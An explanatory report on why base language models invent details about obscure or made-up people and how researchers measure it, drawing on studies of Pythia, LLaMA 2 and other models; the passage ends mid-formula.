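# Why base language models invent facts about obscure people, and how this is measured

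## Base models, memorisation and what counts as a fabrication

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. A base model is a language model that has completed only the first and longest stage of training. It can continue a text but has not yet been adapted to answer questions as an assistant. When the text begins with the name of a person who appears seldom or never in the training data, a base model will usually still produce a fluent biography with dates, places and employers, and most of those details will be false. Researchers call this hallucination or, in a narrower sense, fabrication. It also matters for the assistants people use, because they start out as base models.

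### How a base model continues a sentence

A base model might be given the prompt (the text it has to continue) "[name] was born in". The table shows the probabilities it might compute for the next word with each of two names. The figures are illustrative, and the second name is made up.

| Next word | "Albert Einstein was born in" | "Halvor Ellensvik was born in" |
|---|---|---|
| Ulm | 0.62 | 0.00 |
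| Germany | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Oslo | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Bergen | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Norway | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| all years together | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| everything else | 0.11 | 0.34 |

The program then samples the next word, meaning it picks one entry at random, in proportion to these numbers. For Einstein it mostly picks Ulm, which is correct. For Ellensvik it may well pick Oslo, and the resulting sentence is just as grammatical and matter-of-fact. The first column has one dominant entry and the second is spread out, but a reader sees only the word the program picked.

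A setting called temperature, T, controls how closely sampling follows the table. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the program squares each probability, so the ratio of Oslo's probability to Bergen's grows from about 1.6 to about 2.4. As T approaches zero, the program always takes the most likely entry, which for Ellensvik would be Oslo if no single year has a higher probability. A low temperature makes the program repeat the same invention more often, but doesn't make it true.

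The probabilities come from pretraining. The model assigns them to tokens, strings of characters that may be a whole common word or a fragment of a rare one. Developers run the model over a huge amount of text and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that follows. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the text reads "Ulm" and the model gave it a probability of 0.62, the penalty is about 0.48; at 0.01 it would be 4.6. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to reduce the penalty, without checking whether the text is true.

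The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so a model trained to predict text can also write it. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that predicting and writing have different requirements. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working as intended, but a program that composes such sentences from scratch will nearly always describe a lunch that never took place.

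Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) made the chat version of Meta's LLaMA 2 models by training the base model on example answers and then applying reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model towards the kinds of answer that people prefer. A base model has had no post-training, so it may continue a bare question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Researchers therefore place the question in a document with a pattern to follow. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) put fifteen questions with their answers before each test question.

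That format makes an answer very likely, whether or not the model has anything to base it on. Abstention (declining to answer, for example with "I don't know") is also unlikely. Kalai and Vempala note that a model is unlikely to break off mid-sentence to admit ignorance if its training text contains no such retractions.

### Pythia and LLaMA 2

Much of the older evidence comes from two families of models, which differ most in how much outsiders can find out about their training text. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released one of them, Pythia, in 2023 for research use. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes sixteen models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The group trained each size twice, once on a corpus called the Pile and once on a copy of it without near-duplicate documents. Within each set of eight, every model was trained on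 the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens. The group saved 154 snapshots, or checkpoints, of each model during training and published a tool that reconstructs exactly which text the model was trained on at each step.

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes the Pile, a public dataset of 825 GiB of mainly English text from 22 sources. Filtered web pages make up the largest share, at 18%, followed by biomedical papers and books. English Wikipedia makes up only 1.5%, even though each pass over the Pile includes it three times. The dataset also contains US court opinions, Hacker News comments and internal Enron e-mails, so a private person can appear in it even if nobody has written their biography.

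This openness makes Pythia suitable here. A researcher can count how often a name occurs in the training text, read the passages, and compare checkpoints from before and after the model was trained on them. Because all the sizes share the same training data, differences between small and large models can be attributed to scale. *From Loops to Oops* (2024), for instance, showed that larger Pythia models produce more correct facts and also more hallucinations.

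The number of times a name appears in the Pile can differ from the number of times a Pythia model was trained on it. The original Pile has 334 billion tokens by Pythia's own tokenisation, more than the standard models were trained on, so a name can be in the Pile and never have reached the model. The deduplicated copy has 207 billion tokens, and the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times. This hardly matters for a celebrity, but a name with a single mention may have come up zero, one or two times in training. Biderman and colleagues therefore urge researchers to count with their reconstruction tool instead of searching the Pile.

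LLaMA 2 is the larger and stronger family. Meta released base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and trained a 34-billion version that it did not release. It trained all of them on 2 trillion tokens, but Touvron and colleagues describe the corpus only as a new mix of publicly available data that excludes data from Meta's own products. Two of the choices they disclose bear directly on obscure people. They tried to remove sites known to hold a lot of personal information about private individuals, and they repeated the most factual sources more often to "increase knowledge and dampen hallucinations". Nobody outside Meta can count how often a given name appears in the training data, so studies of LLaMA 2 use the person's popularity as a proxy, measured for example by views of their Wikipedia page.

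Both families are old, and Pythia-12B's error rate can't be used to estimate that of a model released in 2026. Researchers keep using them because so few developers publish their training text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes fully open models as much rarer than other kinds and credits Pythia with the blueprint for them. In October 2026 *Learning to Read Out* (2026) still used Pythia as its controlled family, with the newer open family OLMo 2 as a cross-check, and *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) included base models from both Pythia and LLaMA 2 among the 23 it examined.

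### Two kinds of memorisation

Finding a person in the training text does not show what the model retained about them. Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word. The standard test gives the model the first part of a passage and checks whether it produces the second; Biderman and colleagues used 32 tokens for each part. Factual memorisation is the ability to give a fact in wording that was not in the training text. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) test for it in *FictionalQA* by asking the model about facts that appeared in its training text only inside documents. They find that the conditions that favour one kind of memorisation may not favour the other. For example, a model might complete a sentence from an obituary exactly but fail to answer "In what city was she born?"

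Kirchenbauer and colleagues add a third term, stylistic memorisation, for text that resembles the training data in form but not in content. The term fairly describes a fabricated biography, since the model has learned how obituaries and encyclopedia entries are written and invents the details.

Whether a model recalls a fact about a person can depend on which name the question uses. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B for David Guetta's occupation, it correctly answered "DJ", but when they used his pseudonym, Jack Back, it answered "actor". In a preliminary test on pairs of questions that differed only in the name used for the subject, 23.7% of pairs had a correct answer under one name and a wrong answer under the other. Sometimes the less official name produced the correct answer. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has no information about a person.

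### Hallucination, fabrication and calibration

From here on, "hallucination" means a plausible but false statement that a model produces, whatever the cause. This is close to the dictionary definition that Kalai and Vempala quote, and to the "plausible falsehoods" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have not agreed on this definition. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

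For obscure people, the most important disagreement is about what a statement has to conflict with to count as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the prompt, and treats truth about the world as a separate property, factuality. Suppose someone asks a model in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and the model, whose training data ends in September 2023, answers Tokyo instead of Paris. The answer is false, but it agrees with the training data, so it isn't a hallucination under this definition. The definition does cover a description of a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist.

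There is a good case for this usage because it separates a fault in the model from a gap in its training data, and the two have different remedies. Newer documents would fix the Olympics answer, whereas for the bookshop the model should abstain. The definition is hard to apply, though, because checking a statement against the training data requires access to that data. Bang and colleagues get round this by assuming that developers include Wikipedia, and by making up names that no corpus should contain. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that, for older sets of trivia questions, nobody has generally established that the answers were in the pretraining data.

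Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every definition assumes a reference "world", such as a source document, a database or reality, and that the confusion comes from not stating which one. This report uses reality, mainly because outsiders can check statements against it, and also because a false statement does the same damage to the person it describes whatever the training corpus contained.

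Whether a fabrication is defined as a false claim or as one unsupported by the training data rarely changes the verdict on claims about little-known people, because an invented birthplace is usually both. The definitions give different results when the model repeats a wrong town from a web page in its training data, which is false but supported, or guesses the right town by luck, which is true but unsupported. A measure based on truth will not count the lucky guess as a fabrication.

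A fabrication is a hallucination in which the model supplies a specific detail that it has no knowledge of. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) similarly sorts errors by what was in the training data. In type A, the correct fact was there. In type B, an incorrect fact was there or the model took a fact out of context. In type C, which the paper calls fabrication, neither a correct nor an incorrect version was there. These types match the definition above imperfectly for obscure people. If the Pile gives someone's birthplace once and the model retained nothing of it, a wrong answer is type A, even though the model knew no more about the birthplace than if the page had never existed.

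Kim and colleagues test the model itself by asking the same question in up to thirty paraphrases, with varied instructions and sampling settings. They call the original error a semantic illusion if any version produces the right answer, and a confabulation if no version produces either the right answer or an expression of uncertainty. The labels stabilise after about ten paraphrases. This second category is probably the closest thing to a working test for fabrication, but it gives only an upper limit, because another phrasing might still have produced the right answer.

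A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.14 to Oslo as the birthplace of each of a thousand real but obscure people with Norwegian names. If about 140 of them were born there, the model is calibrated on this point. But when sampling picks Oslo for one of them, the resulting sentence is false about 86% of the time. A well-calibrated model can therefore still fabricate often, and Kalai and Vempala proved a theorem about this connection.

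According to Kalai and colleagues, base models often seem to be calibrated, and post-trained models less so. The evidence they reproduce comes from GPT-4 answering multiple-choice questions with a single letter, which is quite different from writing a biography. Free text can state the same fact in many ways, so Kalai and Vempala define calibration over pieces of information rather than tokens.

### Why people make a good test

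Kalai and Vempala distinguish systematic facts, which follow from rules a model could learn, from arbitrary facts, which do not. For example, it is a systematic fact that 572 is less than 120,523. A person's birth date is arbitrary because a model cannot derive it from the name, so the model has either memorised the date or has to guess. Names are also plentiful, and some, like Einstein's, appear in text far more often than the name of someone whose birthday is mentioned once, in an obituary. Experimenters can also invent names that appear nowhere in the text.

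*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4, a post-trained model, gave birth dates more accurately for public figures who were more likely to be mentioned in online text. It was right for 99% of the most likely group and 23% of the least likely. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, another post-trained model, for Kalai's own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in the right season.

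Some attributes expose a guess better than others. A correct birthday is strong evidence of memory, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. A birthplace is much easier to guess. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model may complete with "Sweden" because it retained the fact or merely because the name looks Swedish. A test limited to countries will therefore overstate how much some models have memorised.

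People also differ from most other test material in that the subject may be real. An invented employer or criminal conviction becomes a claim about whoever has that name, and if that person appears on only three web pages, a reader has very little to check the claim against.

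## What a base model writes after a name it does not know

A biography prompt can be as short as "The following is a bio of Halvor Ellensvik:", with the made-up name from the table above. The name is unfamiliar, but the training text contains many short biographies, most of which open with the subject's name, date of birth, nationality and occupation. The model therefore gives a high probability to a continuation in that form, although it can infer little from the name beyond a likely country.

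An encyclopedia biography calls for specific details. After "Halvor Ellensvik (born", the model assigns nearly all of the probability to days, months and years, because those follow in real biographies. Encyclopedias almost never say at that point that the date is unknown. So the model samples a date, perhaps 14 March 1951, and a few words later an occupation, perhaps footballer.

Each detail then becomes part of the model's input, because the program feeds all the text so far back into the model to get the next token. Nothing in that input separates the words the user typed from the words the program sampled. Once "footballer" appears, clubs and goals become likely and law degrees unlikely. Once "1951" appears, a debut around 1970 becomes more likely than one in 1995. The details of the resulting life story agree with each other because later guesses depended on earlier ones, and readers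 may mistake that agreement for a sign of truth.

A base model can also keep writing after the biography is complete, adding a list of references or a biography of somebody else. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues explain that developers often train base models on sequences of a fixed length, so the models continue to the length limit instead of producing the marker that ends a text. One model in their tests, given the start of a list of 25 halogens, wrote a list that began with caesium and neon. It then added installation instructions for periodic table software and a note on the software's licence.

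### Confident wording and low probability

A fabricated biography sounds matter-of-fact because biographies usually do. Words like "possibly" rarely follow "was born in", so the model gives them a low probability whether it concentrates its probability for the town on one place or spreads it over fifty.

Repeated sampling gives some indication of how spread out those probabilities are. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each question at a temperature of 1. They used another language model to reduce each answer to its content, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same, and took the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. They tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, their confidence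 matched their accuracy well. On questions where about 70% of the samples agreed, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time. The match was unreliable in post-trained models and in base models that wrote out their reasoning first.

A reader who sampled ten biographies of Ellensvik would therefore probably see several different birthplaces and could conclude that the model doesn't know the real one. This kind of calibration is an average over a whole set of questions, such as trivia or school mathematics, so it doesn't guarantee that a model is calibrated on obscure people. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment on synthetic biographies in which a model was overconfident about people it had not seen, but less confident than it was about people it had seen.

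Asking the model to state its confidence works much less well. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 models rate their own answers from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probabilities the models had assigned to those answers. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135, where 1 is perfect agreement. Smaller base models tended to write 8 or 10 whatever the question. A base model fills in a confidence score like any other part of a format, with whatever usually appears there.

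### Repetition, degenerate text and fabrication

Fabrication is one of several things a base model may do when it lacks the facts a prompt calls for. Ivgi and colleagues distinguish three "fallback behaviors". In sequence repetition, the model copies something it has already written. In degenerate text, it follows a pattern with small changes, such as rephrasing earlier sentences or listing near-identical web addresses. The third is hallucination. The researchers mainly studied what determines which behavior appears.

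The researchers tested base models from four families: Pythia in all eight sizes, LLaMA 2, Llama 3, and OLMo, whose training data is public. They also tested post-trained versions. The prompts came from four datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaFacts | 95 questions, each with a short list of well-known answers | "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings" |
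| BioGeneration | 125 people, 25 at each of five levels of popularity | "The following is a bio of Harrison Ford:" |
| Qampari | 100 list questions with answers from Wikipedia | "The following 25 manga were drawn by Ryoichi Ikegami:" |
| FakeQampari | the Qampari questions with an invented name in place of the real one | "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura:" |

Each list prompt ended with "1." on a new line, which led the models to write a numbered list. No question in TriviaFacts has more than 15 correct answers, so a model that fills all 25 places must run out of correct ones. The researchers labelled each item as correct or hallucinated the first time it appeared, and as repeated every time after that.

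In one example, the researchers asked the model for 25 planets in our solar system. It listed the eight planets correctly, added Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, and then repeated the last four three more times to reach 25. After that it started the same list from the top. The five wrong answers count as hallucinations, but they are all real objects in the solar system. FakeQampari is closer to the case of an obscure person. The researchers had ChatGPT suggest plausible names and checked by hand that nobody relevant had them, so any manga the model attributes to Haru Tanemura, one of those names, is a fabrication.

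On these invented names, Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters hallucinated in about 15% of their answers. The larger Pythia models hallucinated in over 30%, with less repetition. None of the models declined to answer.

The rise from 15% to 30% shows that larger models invent a greater variety of things, but it is little evidence of how much of their output is false. No answer on FakeQampari can be correct, so a repeated answer is a repeated fabrication. Yet a small model that invents one title and copies it 24 times scores only 4% for hallucination, although all 25 lines are false. The variety still matters because a reader can easily see that a page of identical lines is broken, but could mistake seven or eight different titles by a manga artist for real information.

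On TriviaFacts, where correct answers exist, larger Pythia models gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and repeated themselves less. Pythia-6.9B changed in the same way during training. After 2 to 4 billion tokens it mostly repeated items, while later checkpoints produced more correct answers and a larger number of distinct wrong ones. Pythia-12B and the OLMo models showed the same pattern. Post-training made most models repeat themselves even less and hallucinate even more.

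The results were similar when the models wrote biographies in ordinary prose. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 and used an automatic checker that splits a text into single statements and compares each with the person's Wikipedia page. For the rarest people, larger Pythia models made more statements, and a larger share of them were false. The checker's developers, however, had found that larger models within a family were generally more accurate.

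### The order within one text

The three behaviours also tend to appear in sequence within a single text. Pythia-12B's lists nearly always began with correct items, moved on to wrong ones and ended in repetition. Ivgi and colleagues compared the order of the labels with random shuffles for fourteen models on two datasets, and in every case the difference was too large to be plausibly due to chance (p < 10⁻⁸). Part of this order follows from how the labels are defined, since a repetition can only come after the item it repeats, but that doesn't explain the shift from correct answers to wrong ones.

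A biography of the Spanish actress Elsa Pataky, written by Llama 3 8B, shows the sequence. It opens with her best-known films, mostly correctly, and gives the right date and place of birth. It then names her parents, two older brothers and a first film role, and the checker labelled all of these details false. Next it restates the earlier film roles in slightly different words, then repeats whole passages exactly. Pataky is well known, and for someone who rarely appears in the model's training data, the correct opening would be much shorter or missing.

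The researchers measured the gradual slide into repetition by dividing the number of different tokens in a text by its total number of tokens. Wikipedia articles of up to 512 tokens typically score 0.7 to 0.8. In biographies of rare people, the weaker models' scores fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, meaning more than half of the tokens had appeared earlier in the text. Llama 3 8B's score declined more slowly.

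Loops are hard to leave because repetition makes further repetition more likely. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2022) in which the probability of repeating a sentence rose almost steadily with each repetition, then levelled off at a high value. According to *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), models may learn to copy because repetition is common in the training text, and smaller models resort to copying more often. High probability is therefore a less reliable sign of knowledge in a loop, where the hundredth copy of a false sentence may get a probability close to 1. Probabilities and repeated samples are more informative at the start of a text than after several hundred tokens of the model's own output.

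A model that does not know a name might also recite a passage from its training text, such as somebody else's obituary. Earlier research had used very unusual prompts to get language models to produce long verbatim passages. Ivgi and colleagues checked for such copying by searching training text for stretches of 8 and 16 tokens from the output, especially at points where a model had changed topic. The copied sequences they found were at most a few tokens long and were stock phrases, such as the standard opening line of a Java program. The search shows that the fabricated biographies in these tests were new text, although a surname or a date could still have come from a particular page.

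### What temperature changes

Most of these experiments used greedy decoding, equivalent to a temperature of zero. Greedy decoding encourages loops, so Ivgi and colleagues also sampled five answers per question at a range of temperatures. As the temperature rose, Pythia-12B repeated itself less, hallucinated more and gave fewer correct answers.

Sampling loses some correct answers because it doesn't always pick the most likely token. Suppose the first token of a correct item has a probability of 0.51. Greedy decoding always picks it. At a temperature of 1, sampling misses it in 49% of runs, and the text continues from a different token that is probably wrong. The researchers also tried nucleus sampling, which samples only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total p. A larger p admits less likely tokens, and it also replaced repetitions with hallucinations.

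Text-generation researchers have known of this trade-off since 2019. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, showed that always favouring the most likely text leads to loops, while sampling from all tokens introduces words to which the model assigns very low probability. One of its unrestricted samples contained a new word, "umidauda", apparently a species of bird. *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text* (Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues, 2019) found that nucleus sampling and a similar method made text less repetitive but also less verifiable against Wikipedia.

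*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022) tried to avoid this trade-off by varying the randomness within each sentence. Its hypothesis is that randomness does more damage late in a sentence than at the beginning. The method gradually lowers p through each sentence, down to a fixed minimum, then resets it for the next so that it doesn't stay low in a long text. This suits biographies, where a sentence usually begins with a name or a pronoun and ends with a detail such as the town or the employer. But, like a low temperature, the method can only help if the right detail is already the most likely one.

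### Giving the model a way to stop

The Olympic rings have only five colours, so a prompt for 25 pushes a model toward false answers. Ivgi and colleagues therefore removed the number and began the lists with lines such as "The following colors are in the Olympic rings:". A model could now list the five colours and move on to something else, but the Pythia models rarely did. From the smaller to the larger models, the average number of repeated items per list fell from 16.4 to 9.7, while the average number of hallucinated items rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

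In another experiment the researchers put three finished lists before each question to show the base models that a list could end early. The lists gave the moons of Mars, the species of the main characters in *The Lion King*, and the vegetables in a Greek salad. Each heading still announced 25 items, but the list ended when the true answers ran out, after two, six and five items respectively, and the next list began. A model that continued this pattern would give the answers it had and then change the topic, which is the closest a base model comes to abstaining in this format.

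Pythia and OLMo hardly changed. They stopped slightly more often, but still averaged more than seven hallucinated items per list. Pythia-410M seemed to be an exception only because, as the researchers found when they read its output, it usually wrote a list of five items, often with repetitions, and then repeated that list indefinitely. LLaMA 2 changed much more, and Llama 3 more still. They often switched topic early, in some cases leaving as many as 20 of the 25 places empty on average. Even in these families, the proportion of hallucinated items grew with model size.

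This means that not every base model has to fabricate constantly, and that some of the fabrication comes from a prompt that gives no example of stopping. It is less clear whether the Llama models stopped because they had no further likely answers or because all three example lists were short. An example with twenty correct items would help to separate the two explanations.

The researchers told post-trained models, which are trained to follow instructions, to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more. Nearly all of the models hallucinated more than before.

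### How far the set-up shapes the result

The heading "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura" presupposes that the artist exists and has drawn 25 manga. Tests on post-trained models show how much such an assumption can matter. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked six models about more than 60,000 invented technical terms, events, works and places, though no people. The models answered as if the thing existed in 16.2% of cases when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. The difference was largest for Gemma 3 12B, whose rate on a subset of invented terms rose from 33% to 87%.

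The rates in *From Loops to Oops* therefore apply to prompts that assume the subject exists. This is realistic for biographies, because a request for someone's life story also assumes that the person exists.

Models might respond differently to invented names than to the names of real but obscure people. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on invented concepts and on real ones, across 64 combinations of model, dataset and type of question. The correlation was 0.755 for rare real concepts, which appeared at most 15 times in a corpus of over two trillion tokens, and 0.322 for common ones. This supports using invented names as a substitute for rare ones, at least in post-trained models and for things other than people.

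Greedy decoding probably inflates the amount of repetition in the main results, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the shift towards hallucination in larger models also appeared at a temperature of 0.5.

The evidence from the biographies is weaker than the evidence from the lists. For the lists, the researchers matched answers against a fixed key and found their processing correct in over 95% of the cases they checked by hand. For the biographies, they used GPT-3.5 to extract and judge the statements, and assumed that its errors were about equally common in all models' output. GPT-3.5 made such errors in the Pataky biography. It labeled the statement that *The Orphanage* is a film as correct at one point and as a hallucination further down. It also labeled the true statement that *The OA* is a Netflix series as a hallucination, when the actual error was to give Pataky a part in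 it. One invented credit can thus produce several hallucination labels, and a larger model that writes more about each film will get more of them. The biography results agree with the list results in direction, but their exact proportions are unreliable.

The comparison between sizes is best supported for Pythia, where eight models had the same training data. For LLaMA 2, it uses only two sizes, 7 and 70 billion parameters. Ivgi and colleagues left out the 13-billion model because its output was almost always extremely poor, and they suspected that someone had uploaded faulty weights. Their suspicion is reasonable, because they published samples of the incoherent output and the 13-billion chat version worked normally. Still, they excluded the model after seeing its results, and two sizes can't show whether the change with size is steady.

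### When one error leads to another

Because every sampled word becomes input, an early mistake could cause later ones. Zhang, Press and colleagues tested this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) by giving ChatGPT and GPT-4 a set of 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A third asked whether a number is prime, a third whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and a third whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models gave their answer in the first token more than 95% of the time, before any reasoning steps, and most of their answers were wrong.

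They then justified those answers. After denying that 9677 is prime, GPT-4 offered the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9685. In a separate conversation, it recognised that 13 does not divide 9677. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false justifications when shown them in isolation, and ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own. The models made these false claims because the text already contained a "No" and a consistent continuation had to support it, not because they lacked the knowledge. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the wrong answers, but when the reasoning contained a wrong step, later steps built on it.

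*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to learned associations. In its account, wrong text in the context makes further wrong output more likely, much as a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely.

This account only partly fits biographies of unknown people, because snowballing in the strict sense requires an early error to override something the model has learned. The model has no knowledge of Ellensvik, so it would invent the details of his career whichever occupation it wrote first, and the word "footballer" only determines which false details follow. An early error could do more damage for a real person about whom the model retained one or two facts. If the text has already called a botanist a footballer, the model is unlikely to produce the title of her book on mosses, even if it could have done so after a better start.

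Zhang and colleagues only hypothesized that snowballing occurs in open-ended text. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested this with biographies of 183 people written by GPT-4o, a post-trained model. They falsified the first sentence, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and let the model continue. The share of correct statements in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Across all the text after the first sentence, the share rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

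Length mattered more. Biographies of about 100 words were 94.5% correct, and those of about 500 words were 90.5% correct. The researchers then compared 400 words on one part of someone's life with 200 words on each of two parts. For early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% when the model covered one at a time and 88.3% when it covered both. The researchers concluded that the model uses its more reliable facts first and turns to doubtful ones when it has to write more.

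This agrees with the order in the Pythia lists, where correct answers come before wrong ones. It doesn't show whether early errors matter for obscure people. A slightly wrong birth date barely constrains the rest of a biography, whereas a wrong profession would commit it to a whole wrong career. GPT-4o also had plenty of correct facts about most of these people to return to, while a base model continuing an unfamiliar name has few or none.

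### Newer base models

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole of *From Loops to Oops* on base models released in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent test is *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026), which included the base versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both released in 2024. Guo and Tan invented 2,000 names of organisms and medicines by recombining real names, then asked the models to describe each one, using greedy decoding. An automatic judge, which agreed with human annotators on 91% of a sample, decided whether each answer treated the organism or medicine as real. LLaMA-3-8B's answers did for 73% of the names, and Qwen2.5-7B's did for 94%.

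Neither base model declined more often on invented names than on questions about real subjects from Wikipedia. LLaMA-3-8B declined on 27% of the invented names, and the judge classed 29% of its responses about real subjects as refusals. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 6% and 18%. The comparison is rough because the two tasks used different questions, but it makes the 27% weak evidence that LLaMA-3-8B sometimes distinguished unfamiliar names. After instruction tuning, LLaMA-3-8B treated invented names as real more often (96%), and Qwen2.5-7B did so less often (80%).

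Guo and Tan mainly studied diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over many passes instead of writing it from left to right. The two they tested accepted even more of the invented names, 87% for LLaDA-8B and 98.5% for Dream-7B, whose training started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024), in *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, likewise found hallucination in every architecture they compared. A model can fabricate without writing one word after another, although that order explains why a fabricated biography is coherent.

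## Where the invented details come from

A model that has never seen the name Halvor Ellensvik will still give Oslo a far higher probability than Hanoi as his birthplace, because its guesses follow patterns in the training text. An invented detail may come from the name, the most common answers to a question, the usual contents of a biography, or facts about somebody else.

### What a name suggests

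Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, measured how strongly language models connect names with nationalities. Their dataset, Wiki-Nationality, contains the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than nine thousand people from fifteen countries. They replaced each person's name with the name of someone from another country and left the rest of the text unchanged. In one article, the French sprinter Antoine Richard became Naoki Tsukahara.

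Two models trained to write summaries, BART and PEGASUS, summarised the altered articles. The article still said the sprinter was from France, but BART wrote that he "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother". The researchers counted a hallucination whenever a summary gave the nationality associated with the new name. They also tested the models without an article, by having them fill the blank in "[Name] is a citizen of ...".

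| Origin of the inserted name | BART summaries with the false nationality | PEGASUS summaries with the false nationality | BART's accuracy from the name alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% | 14.3% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% | 54.5% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% | 71.2% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% | 35.3% |

PEGASUS made fewer of these errors because it mostly copies phrases from the article. In both models, the countries that were easiest to guess from a name also appeared falsely in summaries most often, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. One explanation Ladhak and colleagues suggest is that some languages, such as Japanese and Vietnamese, are associated with a single country, while Swahili is spoken in several.

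The inserted names belonged to people with Wikipedia pages, so the models might have remembered their nationalities. The researchers therefore repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia. The rates were still 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese ones, against 4% for German and 2% for French, so the form of the name was apparently enough to produce the difference.

BART and PEGASUS are old models and had a different task, but the result probably understates the effect on biographies. Those models were given an article that contradicted what the name suggested, whereas a prompt that contains only a name has nothing to correct the guess.

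Newer models are good at this kind of inference. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared models' guesses with the race that voters in Florida and North Carolina reported when they registered. The best result was 84.7% correct, compared with 68.2% for a standard statistical method that uses surnames and neighbourhoods. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that accuracy also holds for generated names that appear in no voter file, so the models can't simply be recalling individual voters. The prompts there also gave the voter's county, so the accuracy did not come from the name alone.

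### Common answers and the biography template

A model is likely to give some answers whatever name is in the prompt. Saynova and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because London often follows "was born in" in the training text. To detect such defaults, they replaced the name with "He" or "She" and checked whether the original answer was still among the ten most likely next tokens. GPT-2 XL, a base model from 2019, gave Canada as the citizenship of Balo Windhair, an invented person, and the test flagged this answer as a default. When the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the point where the model makes its prediction, default answers became slightly more likely.

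The invented details also depend on the kind of document the model is writing. Encyclopedia entries usually give an occupation and obituaries usually list surviving relatives, so the model may give the same unknown person a football career in an encyclopedia entry and three grandchildren in an obituary.

Common answers can also displace rarer ones that were in the training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this overshadowing in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. In their example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un. They trained models from scratch, including five sizes of Pythia, on statements made of random tokens. Statements in each group shared most of their tokens and differed in a short part, and one version was 2 to 100 times as common as the other.

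The models often gave the common version's answer to the rare version's prompt, and the rate R of this error, relative to how well the model recalled the common version, followed a logarithmic law:

R(P) = α log(P / P₀)

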